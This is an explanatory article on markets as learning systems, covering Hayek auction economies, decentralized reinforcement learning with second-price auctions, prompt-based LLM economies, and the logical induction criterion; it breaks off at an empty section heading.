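The programs were not given a value for a half-finished stack. A closer that bid 6.2 for the finished stack would lose 0.2 every time and soon disappear. One that bid 5 would survive only until a competitor bid more, so selection pushes the closer's bid toward 6. Stacker R can then sell for more, which leads competitors to raise the bids for its job too, and the same happens at each earlier step in the chain.

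Value spreads backward as it does in the bucket brigade, but a Hayek3 program never changes its bidding formula. Prices improve because programs with better formulas replace the others. The evolved bids also satisfy the condition for a stable chain, since later programs generally pay more than earlier ones.

Baum and Durdanovic recorded the first and last winning bids on each problem during training. The two separated when the system began to solve problems effectively, with the last bid closely following the reward and the first staying lower. By then, the size of a bid indicated whether a position was near the goal or far from it.

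### How far Hayek3 got in Blocks World

Training started with single blocks and moved to taller stacks as the success rate rose. With NumCorrect, Hayek3 learned within a few hundred thousand problems to copy 100-block stacks almost every time. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of programs acted in turn on each of these problems, each making tens of moves, and the only reward came at the end. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium 2, after which the system solved new 200-block problems in a few seconds. With 10 or 20 colours, the next block needed was more often out of reach, and runs consistently solved problems with up to 50 blocks, using as many as 3,000 programs.

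Without NumCorrect, the programs had to build their own measure of progress. They evolved a loop that compared the two stacks from the bottom up but left out the check for the end of the template. With this approximation, they solved stacks of about 50 blocks.

The correct loop required a large change all at once, and half of the change was useless on its own. Baum and Durdanovic got around this by adding a random node to the language, which runs one of two pieces of code with equal probability. A program with one good piece and one bad piece earns an amount between what each would earn alone, so it may survive long enough for a mutation to make the good piece permanent. With this addition, Hayek3 consistently discovered the exact count. But its version took hundreds of slow instructions where the hand-coded function took one, which made runs perhaps 100 times slower. After a week, it could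 consistently solve only 20-block problems. Baum and Durdanovic expected a faster computer to make up the difference, because the learning curve had the same shape as before.

A neural network trained for comparison by temporal-difference learning reached stacks of about eight blocks with NumCorrect and four without. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without a market, solved 80% of four-block problems and 30% of five-block ones in its best run. Both had an easier version of the task, in which the system did not have to detect when it was finished. However, Hayek3 had advantages over the network besides its market, because the network judged one move at a time and saw only the top five blocks of each stack, whereas a Hayek3 program could try out a long sequence of moves before bidding.

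Blocks World is also easier than the Towers of Hanoi, which Baum compared his problems to. In that puzzle, the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that any block in Blocks World may go on top of any other, so the number of moves grows only in proportion to the height of the stack.

### Programs that create programs

Random mutation finds good programs slowly, so Baum and Durdanovic also tried to make the economy learn how to create them. They added "creation agents", which do not bid. A creation agent either builds a new program directly or looks for a pattern in a randomly chosen program and replaces that pattern with something else. It funds the new program and receives a share of the profits. If the new program is a modified version of an older one, half of that share goes to whoever holds the rights to the original code, a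 simple form of intellectual property.

Some creation agents evolved useful ways to modify sequences of moves. In a control run, creation agents paid for offspring as usual, but the system replaced each offspring with a randomly mutated program. After a week, the run with real creation agents performed 30% to 50% better than the control. However, matching patterns took so much computing time that the whole system did no better than the simpler one, which used only mutation.

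### Rubik's Cube and Rush Hour

Hayek made only partial progress on Rubik's Cube. In one set-up, it was given a hand-coded count of correct faces but rewarded only for fully restoring the cube. It learned to solve 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. In another, it started with thoroughly scrambled cubes and was rewarded for the number of pieces it got right in a fixed order. It learned to place about ten, enough to complete the first layer and two pieces of the second.

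Every version stopped improving after a few days. As more of the cube is put in place, making progress without disturbing it takes longer sequences of moves, and the programs could not find these sequences in small steps. Hayek4 had the same problem. Payments can reward useful code only after mutation has produced it. This may be less of an obstacle in *Economy of Minds* (2026), where the traders are language models.

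Rush Hour is a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars back and forth on a 6 × 6 grid to let a marked car out. Baum and Durdanovic trained the system on the 40 puzzles in the box, starting with easier versions that had fewer cars. Across all runs, it solved 15 of the original puzzles. A typical run could solve about five at a time, and the best run could solve nine. Genetic programming with the same instructions solved only the simplified versions.

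In one solution, the winning bids were 6.75, 7.37, 9.21, 13.74 and 13.85, and the final reward was 13. The first three winners each received the next winner's bid, making profits of 0.62, 1.84 and 4.53. A single program won the last two auctions, so it paid the final bid to itself. It paid 13.74 for control and collected 13, a loss of 0.74, though it made money on other puzzles. On puzzles the system failed to solve, the bids stayed low throughout.

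In *Evolving a compact, concept-based Sokoban solver*, Schaul (2005) later used a Hayek economy for Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes barrels onto marked squares. With hand-coded modules for common manoeuvres, the system evolved code that solved some interesting levels. Schaul had only six months and did not finish the larger project.

### The 2001 reimplementation

Baum and Durdanovic reported that Hayek4 had evolved a set of five rules that could solve Blocks World problems of any height. When Kwee and colleagues reimplemented Hayek4, their system usually stopped improving at a height of about five blocks. They found the original difficult to reproduce and wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art".

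They also put the five rules into the system by hand, and the economy reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. The market could run good rules, so the failure lay in finding and keeping them.

The payments were uneven in one four-block problem, which took eleven moves. The rule that cleared stack 1 bid 7.78 for each of the first three moves, two other rules bid 8.07 for each of the next seven, and the rule for placing the last block bid 35.80. The reward was 100, so before taxes and payments to parents, the last move earned 64.20 and the one before it earned 27.73. Six moves in the middle earned nothing, because the next rule paid exactly what the current one had paid. Each of these rules bid the same amount in every position where it applied, whereas a Hayek3 program could compute a higher bid as the stack grew.

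Kwee and colleagues then let the five rules produce offspring, with mutation still turned off, and progress became much slower. In their version, a new program always bid 0.01 more than the highest existing bid, so it won any auction in which it could act. This gave every new program a trial but also let untested programs interrupt a solution that already worked.

Newcomers also caused trouble in Hayek3. They often made the system fail, so Baum and Durdanovic calculated the scores on their learning curves only from problems in which no new program had appeared. They pointed out that a user could get this higher level of performance at any time by suspending reproduction. That works once training is over, but a system that has to keep learning while it acts would continue to suffer failures caused by new programs.

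The 2001 result raises doubts about how robust Hayek's design is. Baum and Durdanovic had found that changing the settings within reasonable limits made no obvious difference, though they had done little tuning and saw considerable random variation between runs. Kwee and colleagues found that several settings needed tuning, and still could not get their system past small stacks. But their result does not refute the 200-block result, because it concerns a different version of Hayek. They also made changes of their own, allowing only one rule per program, paying a fixed reward whatever the height of the stack, and adjusting bids by temporal-difference learning.

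### A task that needs one bit of memory

They had more success with a small maze in which the right move depends on something the system can no longer see. A simulated animal starts on the left or the right and has to reach food in the middle. One square on the left looks the same to the animal as one on the right, but it must go east from the left square and west from the right one. No rule that responds only to the current view can handle both squares.

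Kwee and colleagues added a single bit of memory that programs could read and write. After about 1,000 trials, the economy had learned to set the bit to 0 when coming from the left and to 1 when coming from the right. One program then moved east if it read 0, and another moved west if it read 1. The population grew to 1,000 or more programs in the early trials, but only eight remained at the end.

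All their bids had reached 100, the full value of the reward, so each program paid as much as it received and made no further profit. Their wealth could still differ, ranging from about 104 to 951, because wealth and bids were recorded separately. The solution also kept an unnecessary step. If the animal started on the left with the bit at 0, one program changed the bit to 1 before the first move, and another changed it back afterwards. The only program that could make the first move required a 1, and the economy had settled without finding a more general replacement.

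## Do auctions for control work when the bidders are neural networks or language models?

Baum and Durdanovic's argument for the Hayek machine covered one newcomer at a time, leaving open whether a population of self-interested bidders could settle on the best policy. In 2020, *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* proved that a second-price auction has such a settled state. The paper's bidders are neural networks that learn what to bid. Researchers have since run auctions for control among language models.

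### When honest bids produce the best policy

In the 2020 design, each subagent controls one action, such as "go left", and has a network that turns the current state into a bid. The subagents trade control as they do on the robot's grid, but they have no savings and can't go bankrupt. The profit on each sale serves only as a training signal for the winner's network.

If every subagent bid the true value of its action, meaning the immediate reward plus the most reward the society could collect afterward, the best action would always win. As in the robot example, a second-price auction encourages subagents that know what control is worth to them to bid that amount. But a subagent earns only the immediate reward and the next winner's bid, so what control is worth to it depends on how others bid later.

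The proof works backward from the last step. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the last action is worth exactly its reward, so the last subagent should bid that reward. The action before it is worth its own reward plus this bid, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. Truthful bids therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no subagent gains by changing its strategy alone, and they lead the society to follow the best policy. Other equilibria may exist, but in tasks of fixed length only this one remains after repeatedly removing every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse.

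### Why the society needs duplicates

Truthful bidding conflicts with conservation of money. Suppose Up is selling the square beside the charger on the robot's grid. Right bids 10, which is what the square is worth to it, and the runner-up bids 6.

| Payment rule | Right pays | Up receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 6 | 10 | Creates 4 units of money |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 6 | 6 | Up undervalues the square |
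| First-price | Its own bid | The same amount | Right gains by bidding below 10 |

The proof uses the Vickrey rule, under which Up learns the correct value of the square. However, Right could raise its bid to 50 and still pay only 6, and Up would then value the square at 50. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* calls this a market bubble. Under the credit-conserving rule, Up would bid as if the square were worth 6, and might lose to a subagent whose action leads to a reward of only 8.

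The solution is to duplicate every subagent. The second copy of Right also values the square at 10 and bids 10, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal. Right pays 10, Up receives 10, and truthful bidding is still an equilibrium.

The winner then makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues object that independent owners would have no reason to join such a market, or to let anyone copy their agents. This objection matters less inside one program, where the designer can make the copies. But the lack of profit would matter in an economy that charged rent, because subagents that only broke even would go bankrupt.

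### What the networks learned to bid

In the simplest experiment, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Networks with duplicates learned the bids closest to these values and chose the best action most reliably. The experimenters left out a random group of bidders in each round so that every bidder sometimes won and could learn what its action was worth.

A second experiment used a row of states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end and a limit of 20 steps. Without duplicates, no society found the best policy. Under the two rules that conserve money, bids fell almost to zero, so hardly any credit reached the earlier steps. Under the Vickrey rule, the subagent for going left outbid the one for going right, and adding duplicates didn't fix this. The networks draw their bids at random from a learned range, so two copies rarely bid the same amount and the choice of payment rule still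 matters. The society that used the credit-conserving rule with duplicates learned fastest.

A third experiment shows how honest bids can lead to a bad policy when there are no duplicates. In state 1, a subagent called Go can earn 0.5 by moving to state 0. Another, called Back, can earn 0.3 by staying in state 1. In state 0, Back can earn 0.5 by returning to state 1, but Go would cause endless losses. The best policy alternates between the states and earns 0.5 per step.

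Under the credit-conserving rule, a seller receives the second-highest bid. Go bids 0 in state 0, so whoever sells that state receives nothing. Acting in state 1 is therefore worth 0.5 to Go, which bids that amount. Back can earn 0.3 by staying and then sell state 1 for Go's bid of 0.5, so it bids about 0.8. Back keeps winning, so the society stays in state 1 and earns 0.3 per step. With a duplicate of Back, the second-highest bid in state 0 rises to what that state is worth, and the society with duplicates earned more.

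Two larger tests used subagents with more complex actions. In one, a simulated robot had to open a door and reach a green square. Its three subagents were networks, one already trained to open the door, one to reach the green square and one to reach a blue square. When the reward moved to the blue square, the auction adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same three skills. In the other test, subagents had to undo a rotation and a shift so that a fixed classifier could recognize a handwritten digit. They succeeded about 93% of the time.

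### Why learning may miss the equilibrium

The theorem shows that no bidder gains by abandoning truthful bids once everyone is making them, but not that networks starting with arbitrary bids will learn to bid truthfully. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two subagents whose actions are worth 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to bid over 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the worse action keeps winning.

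Duplicates make this outcome less likely. In the main experiments, two copies shared one network, so if one bid about 100, the other did too. The winner would then pay about 100 for something worth 1, and training would lower the bid. In theory, copies with separate networks could still settle on bids of 100 and 0, although performance differed little in the paper's experiments with separate networks.

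All the bidders also learn at once, so the value of winning keeps changing as later subagents adjust their bids. The paper leaves open how such societies learn over time. Gemp and colleagues later found a case in which training went wrong when they used the same learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train bidders for language models in a first-price auction. On a research task, the society succeeded 40.0% of the time with PPO and 73.4% of the time with a simpler rule that lowers the bid after a win and raises it after a loss.

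They trace the failure to PPO comparing the profit from each bid with the subagent's average past profit. As competitors raise their bids, a subagent has to bid more to win. If it bids more and still loses, it earns 0, which is below its past average, so PPO lowers its next bid. PPO may also lower the next bid after a win, because winning with a higher bid may earn less than the past average.

### Changing one decision at a time

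Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, ask why the auction adapts quickly to new tasks. They imagine a burrito stand where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only what the second cook does. They call credit assignment modular if the correction to one decision carries no information about the correction to another, given what happened and how the system was set beforehand.

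They prove that methods like PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are never modular, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and a change to one affects the others. Methods that add up rewards over several steps aren't modular either, because they use the same total in several corrections. Methods that look only one step ahead are modular as long as the sequence of decisions contains no cycles. To keep decisions independent throughout learning, each action also needs its own function. The auction meets both conditions. Q-learning and Sarsa also meet them, without using money, when they keep a separate table entry for each action.

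In one of nine variations of an experiment, the best sequence of three actions changed only in its last step. The auction relearned the task 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, although the two had learned the original task at similar speeds. The auction was also faster than PPO in the other eight variations. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action was slower than the auction in all nine.

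Chang and colleagues also trained the systems on one task, then on another, and then on the first again. The auction recovered more than ten times as fast as PPO, but in this test PPO with separate networks did just as well. The researchers did not test a one-step method without an auction, so the results are better evidence for modular learning than for markets.

### An economy of prompts

*Economy of Minds* (June 2026), by Zhenting Qi and colleagues at Harvard and MIT, describes a market whose subagents are prompts. They all run on the same language model, which does not change during training. Each subagent has some wealth, a fixed bid and two prompts. The model uses the wake-up prompt to decide whether the subagent should compete in the current state, and follows the action prompt if the subagent wins.

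At each step, the subagents that have woken up bid, and the highest bidder acts. Payments follow the bucket brigade, with the first winner paying the house and the last collecting the reward for the finished task.

A new subagent receives its bid the first time it wakes up. The bid is just above the highest competing one, as in the 2001 reimplementation of Hayek, so the newcomer wins its first auction. Suppose an incumbent bids 5 for control that is worth 8. It gains 3 each time it acts and becomes rich, so the system makes a slightly altered copy of its prompt. The copy enters at 5.1 and takes over the work, and one of its descendants may enter at 5.2. This can continue until a newcomer bids more than 8, loses money and goes bankrupt. The winning bid rises toward 8 even though no subagent changes its bid. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the language model, the same constant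 bid for every subagent, and bids in proportion to wealth, but the fixed entry bids worked best.

From time to time, every subagent pays rent, and the system removes any that run out of money. Each replacement gets either a variation on a rich subagent's prompt, which the paper calls exploitation, or a repaired version of a failed subagent's prompt, which it calls exploration. If a subagent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system restores the survivors to their earlier state and repeats the task, so they don't bear the cost of the failed attempt. After training, all payments stop, and the bids only rank the subagents.

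No subagent tries to increase its profit, because selection makes all the adjustments. Gemp and colleagues therefore do not regard these subagents as economic actors.

### Do the surviving bids match what control is worth?

Theorem 1 of *Economy of Minds* concerns a situation that keeps recurring. Let V be the expected income from winning there for the best eligible subagent, counting both reward and the next winner's payment. Let B be the highest bid among subagents that win there infinitely often and never go bankrupt, and let ε be the largest premium a newcomer can receive. In the long run,

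V − ε ≤ B ≤ V

A subagent that bids more than it earns on average will eventually run out of money, which sets an upper limit on the bids that survive. There is also a lower limit, because if the surviving bids are too low, a good newcomer can bid slightly more and still make a profit. Some such newcomers will go bankrupt through bad luck, but with endless opportunities to enter, one will eventually survive.

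The theorem assumes that average income stays the same over time, but that income includes the next winner's bid, which changes as the population evolves. In the experiments, the mathematics problems also got harder during training, and subagents in the hardware-design task earned rewards only for breaking records, which becomes harder with each new record.

It also assumes that whenever bids are too low, there is some chance that a nearly optimal subagent will enter. Hayek failed on Rubik's Cube because mutation could not find the programs the market needed. A language model may be much better than mutation at proposing useful changes, but that needs to be tested.

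The proof also counts only a subagent's income in the situation under study. Suppose a subagent always bids 6 and wakes up equally often in two situations, with winning worth 10 in the first and 4 in the second. It gains 4 in the first and loses 2 in the second, so it survives despite overbidding in the second. The paper acknowledges that each bid averages over the cases in which a subagent wins. Classifier systems had the same problem with rules that matched too many situations, and here the wake-up prompt has to prevent it.

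Another theorem shows that if each auction winner is nearly as good as the best available subagent, the total loss over a task is small. For example, if every winner in a five-step task is at most 0.2 worse than the best choice, the total loss is at most 1. This theorem applies to a market whose bids are already good, while Theorem 1 covers how they become good.

### Results on five tasks

| Task and measure | Economy, mean | Economy, best | Comparison |
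|---|---|---|---|
| MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, correct | 43.9% | 57.0% | One complete agent: 51.9% |
| Financial research, correct | 52.5% | 65.0% | One complete agent: 45.0% |
| Scientific research, correct | 8.5% | 20.0% | Evolving complete agents: 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Hardware design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | – | One complete agent: 43.1 |
| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | Evolving coding agent: 930 |

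On MATH, a set of competition problems, the economy began with planners, executors and verifiers that were limited to answers too short to solve a whole problem. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to a headline result of 57.0%, which beats the complete agent. But that result comes from the best run, and the mean is 8 points below the complete agent's score. The team also took the complete agent's score from official published results instead of measuring it under its own conditions. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, compared with 44.3% for a complete agent.

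In the financial task, each subagent could use only one of four tools for searching and reading company documents. In one training run, the score rose from 45.0% to 60.0%, while a debate among several agents reached 50.0%. The test had 20 questions, so the lead over debate was only two. Adding a subagent with all four tools did not lead to a monopoly.

The scientific task also had 20 test questions, so the best result, 20.0%, was four correct answers. Descendants of one executor were responsible for most of the successful attempts during training. Its prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. The paper argues that these checks reduced the need for separate verifiers and so shortened the chains of subagents. The evidence for shorter chains is mixed, since the first success listed, in episode 8,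 took three steps and a later one, in episode 36, took ten.

The hardware task was to plan how a chip should carry out 24 calculations from an image-recognition network. On average, the economy did 9% better than a complete agent using the same model. A specialised design method averaged 80.2, about twice as high.

In the data-transfer task, subagents repeatedly improved a program for sending data between cloud regions. Over three attempts, the economy's average cost was 28% lower than the coding agent's, and it used 30 episodes where the coding agent used 300 iterations. Much of the text added to the prompts advised caution, such as running cheap checks before requesting an expensive evaluation.

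An economy may call the language model many times for each problem, so it can match a single model's accuracy and still be less efficient. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the team had tested societies of 10 to 17 agents and still planned to compare them with stronger single models at equal computing budgets.

### How much does the auction add?

The team removed parts of the economy one at a time and repeated the financial task:

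| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one question out of 20. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, to well below the 45.0% at which training started. On this task, most of the benefit came from rewriting prompts, especially those of failed subagents. The auction may help indirectly if its payments can be used to tell which prompts to copy and which to repair, but a simpler score might do that too.

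On MATH, the team tried separate versions with rent ten times higher, rewards four times larger, and rewards cut to a fifth. Their mean scores stayed between 39.0% and 41.8%, below the 43.9% for the original settings. The economy was therefore less sensitive to its settings than the 2001 reimplementation of Hayek had been.

For the data-transfer task, the team also ran several agents repeatedly without a market or evolution. The best result had a cost of 999, compared with 673 for the economy. This rules out repeated attempts as the explanation for the economy's lower cost, but it doesn't separate the effect of the auction from that of evolving prompts.

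### Language models with trained bidders

Several other markets among language models appeared in 2026, but in most the agents trade jobs. In *Diagon* (2026), agents post tasks and pay one another to do them, and the market regularly removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Gemp and colleagues' market is closer to Hayek, because its subagents buy the unfinished task, work on it and resell it. Each subagent combines a fixed language model with a small network that learns what to bid, accounting for the cost of running the model.

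There are good reasons to train the bids separately. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to predict whether they could solve 93 software problems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each solved 80.6%, but GPT-5.2's average prediction was 63.2% and Gemini's was 92.9%. In simulated auctions with bids calculated from the models' predictions, Gemini won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. The models also greatly underestimated how much text they would process.

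A model that knows what an item is worth may still not bid that amount. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gives examples of language models that planned to bid slightly below their value to protect a profit, although this reasoning does not apply in a second-price auction. The theorem about truthful bidding assumes subagents that have learned to maximise profit, but a prompted model may not behave that way.

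Gemp and colleagues use a first-price auction, so that money balances without subsidies or exact duplicates. They tested how much competition this requires with subagents that translate between pairs of languages. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost 2 cents. When each pair had a single bidder, the only buyer of Spanish text could bid almost nothing. The French-to-Spanish subagent then couldn't cover its costs and dropped out, and the failure spread back through the market. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the cheaper route. Two of the four bidding methods still did poorly with two bidders for each pair, but every method worked with four bidders.

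*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why competition helps. In general, a first-price auction is only guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best possible total value. The paper proves that the loss can shrink toward zero when several bidders are nearly as good as the best. It models a market that auctions each user's request once, so the result doesn't cover a long chain of resales.

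In the research task above, subagents searched four separate archives of invented news stories and reports, and another subagent wrote the answer. The market scored 73.4%, while a single agent using the same model scored 48.4%. A larger model scored 78.8% at about ten times the market's cost. On HotpotQA, where answers require facts from two paragraphs, the market scored 85.0% and the single agent 84.8%, but the market cost about eight times as much.

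Most of that cost came from a central language model, which rates how useful each subagent would be. It does this before the bidding starts. In the news task, the model is also instructed to score the answer-writer 0 or 1 until the necessary facts have arrived. This fixes much of the order of work in advance, and a system that chose the highest-rated subagent might do nearly as well.

The experiment on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, comes closer to testing the bidding itself. Subagents bid either to improve a solution or to submit it, so the auction determines when to stop. The auction system solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 72.6% for a language model prompted to make the same decision. PPO successfully trained the bidders on practice problems here, but the language model had only a prompt, so training may account for some of the difference.

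## How does a market of traders turn competing heuristics into probabilities?

When Clouds and Calendar bet on rain, the next day's weather settled their bets. Mathematical statements are harder to bet on, because a proof may take years to appear and some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a market designed to price such statements. Its results are proved mathematically rather than tested in experiments.

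### Uncertainty that calculation can remove

Suppose someone knows that a program prints the 87,653rd digit of π but has not worked out the digit. Only calculation would help, not further observation of the world. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty logical, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about something like a coin toss.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a digit that can be calculated. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7", because a true statement follows from anything. A reasoner who obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. A more sensible reasoner would give 7 a probability of about 10% until they had calculated the digit.

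*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes two programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. A program deciding whether to cooperate with unfamiliar code may need some degree of confidence before any proof is available.

### Shares, prices and traders

As in the bet on rain, a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and its price serves as the reasoner's probability. Each day the market posts a price for every statement in some formal language, and traders may buy or sell any number of shares, including fractions, at that price.

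New information comes from a deductive process, a growing list of proved statements. On day n, the list might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

A trader is a program that writes out a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that takes all prices so far, including today's, and gives the number of shares of each statement to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

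Such a trader only has to find one kind of mistake in the prices, whereas Clouds and Calendar each had to supply a probability of rain. For example, one trader compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that...". If the prices are 0.50 and 0.60, the trader buys a tenth of a share of the first and sells a tenth of a share of the second. It gains 0.01 whether or not the statement is true, and it needs no information about what the statement means.

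Strategies must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. Otherwise some statements would have no workable price. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 0.5". At a price of 0.4 it is true and a share is worth 1, while at 0.6 it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would trade at every price. A continuous trader's order must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which the trader does nothing.

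### The logical induction criterion

Defining a successful trader requires a way to value shares in statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues value them using "worlds". A world assigns true or false to every statement, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with every statement proved so far. It may still contain a contradiction that deduction has not reached. A trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each world.

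A trader exploits the market if two things hold across all days and all the worlds still possible on each day:

- Its losses are bounded. There is some fixed amount L such that its holdings are never worth less than −L.
- Its possible gains are not. For any amount G, there is a day and a possible world in which its holdings are worth more than G.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

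Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader bought one share every day. If a proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the 4.50 it spent in the first nine days. From day 10 onward, all its shares are worth 1 and its total profit grows by 0.50 every day without limit, so it exploits the market.

A simpler design would pay out only when a proof appears. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the price would estimate whether the statement has a proof, not whether it is true. If neither a statement nor its negation had a proof, both prices should fall to 0. Valuing shares in worlds avoids this, because in every world either the statement or its negation is true.

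It also rewards traders for spotting connections between statements that never pay out. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of A at 0.20 and 10 shares of B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Later a proof of "A or B" appears, but neither A nor B has been proved. At least one set of shares is worth 10 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least 5.

The logical induction criterion relaxes a requirement from an older argument for the laws of probability. If someone's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer them a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that they will accept but that is certain to lose them money. Avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing every logical fact, since a bookmaker who knows one more fact can profit from it. The criterion requires only that no efficient strategy can keep profiting forever.

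The logical induction criterion allows any finite amount of error. A market that set every price to 0 on day 23 and returned to normal on day 24 would still be a logical inductor.

### How to find prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one in three steps.

The first step gives each trader a budget b. Before each trade, the algorithm calculates how much the trader would have left in every world still possible, given its budget and its past gains and losses. If the trade could lose more than that in any of those worlds, the algorithm scales it down until it can't. A trader whose holdings have already been worth −b or less in a possible world stops trading for good. These limits don't affect a trader whose losses always stay below b, so any trader that exploits the market still does so with a large enough budget.

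The second step combines all efficient traders into one "trading firm". A computer can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off programs that overrun. Trader k joins on day k, and the firm runs a copy of it for each budget 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up. The firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2. If any copy could gain without limit, so could the firm, because it receives a fixed fraction of those gains and can lose at most 2 on everything else.

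In the third step, the algorithm sets prices to keep this firm from profiting. It has access to the firm's strategy, so it can compute what the firm would order at any prices. A rule could raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, lower it by the number the firm would sell, and keep the result between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either orders nothing, buys shares that already cost 1, or sells shares that already cost 0, so its trades cannot make a profit.

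The algorithm searches through fractions until it is so close to such a point that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than 1. If any efficient trader gained without limit, the firm would too, so no efficient trader exploits these prices.

### One day with two traders

Suppose only two of the market's traders, each with a budget of 1, bet on the statement "program Q prints 0 on input 50". Trader 1, Tally, has counted how often Q printed 0 on earlier inputs. It orders 4 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, so it buys below 0.6 and sells above it. Trader 2, Rule, has noticed that Q usually prints 0 when a related program does, and it orders 4 × (0.9 − p) shares. Tally's weight is 2^(−2) = 1/4, and Rule's is 2^(−3) = 1/8.

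The firm's order is ¼ × 4(0.6 − p) + ⅛ × 4(0.9 − p) = 1.05 − 1.5p, which is zero at p = 0.70. At that price Tally sells 0.4 of a share and Rule buys 0.8, and their weights of ¼ and ⅛ reduce each trade to 0.1 of a share. If the statement is false, Rule's weighted loss of 0.07 equals Tally's weighted gain, so the firm breaks even. It also breaks even if the statement is true.

Now suppose Rule lost 0.74 on earlier statements and has 0.26 left. It can no longer afford its usual order, so the algorithm scales the order down to what 0.26 will buy, and the price moves:

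| | Price | Tally sells | Rule buys | Each after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule has its full budget | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Rule has 0.26 left | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

If the statement turns out to be false, this copy of Rule loses its last 0.26 and never trades again. The copy with a budget of 2 keeps trading with half the weight, and the copy with a budget of 3 with a quarter of the weight.

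Wealth therefore affects traders differently from Kelly bettors, whose stakes rise automatically as they win. A trader's weight in the firm never changes. Past gains only raise the limit on what it may stake, and it stakes more only if its own strategy calls for larger trades. Losses lower the limit, and a heuristic that keeps losing survives only in copies with smaller and smaller weights. Traders don't have to be matched with one another, because the price-setting algorithm takes the other side of the firm's order.

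### Why each price settles down

Most of what Garrabrant and colleagues prove follows from the criterion alone, whatever algorithm produces the prices. They usually assume that the prices have some fault and then describe an efficient trader that would exploit it.

The price of each statement converges because a logical inductor's prices can't be exploited, and a trader could exploit a price that never settled. Such a price would fall below some level, say 0.40, and rise above some higher level, say 0.60, infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.40 and sell it once the price passed 0.60, for a profit of at least 0.20 each time. It would never own more than one share, so it would never risk more than 0.40, but its profit would reach at least 20 after 100 rounds and keep growing without limit.

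The trader has to be continuous, so in the full proof it buys gradually as the price falls from 0.45 to 0.40 and sells gradually as it rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The limit of one share is also necessary, because a trader that bought 10 shares in the first round, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third would profit every time, but its possible losses would grow without bound, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

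A similar argument shows that the price of a statement cannot approach 0 unless the statement has a disproof. A trader with 1 unit of money could spend 1/2 on one share when the price fell below 1/2, 1/4 on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. If the price kept falling toward 0, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares for a total of 1. Without a disproof, there is always a possible world in which all of those shares pay.

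### What else follows from the criterion

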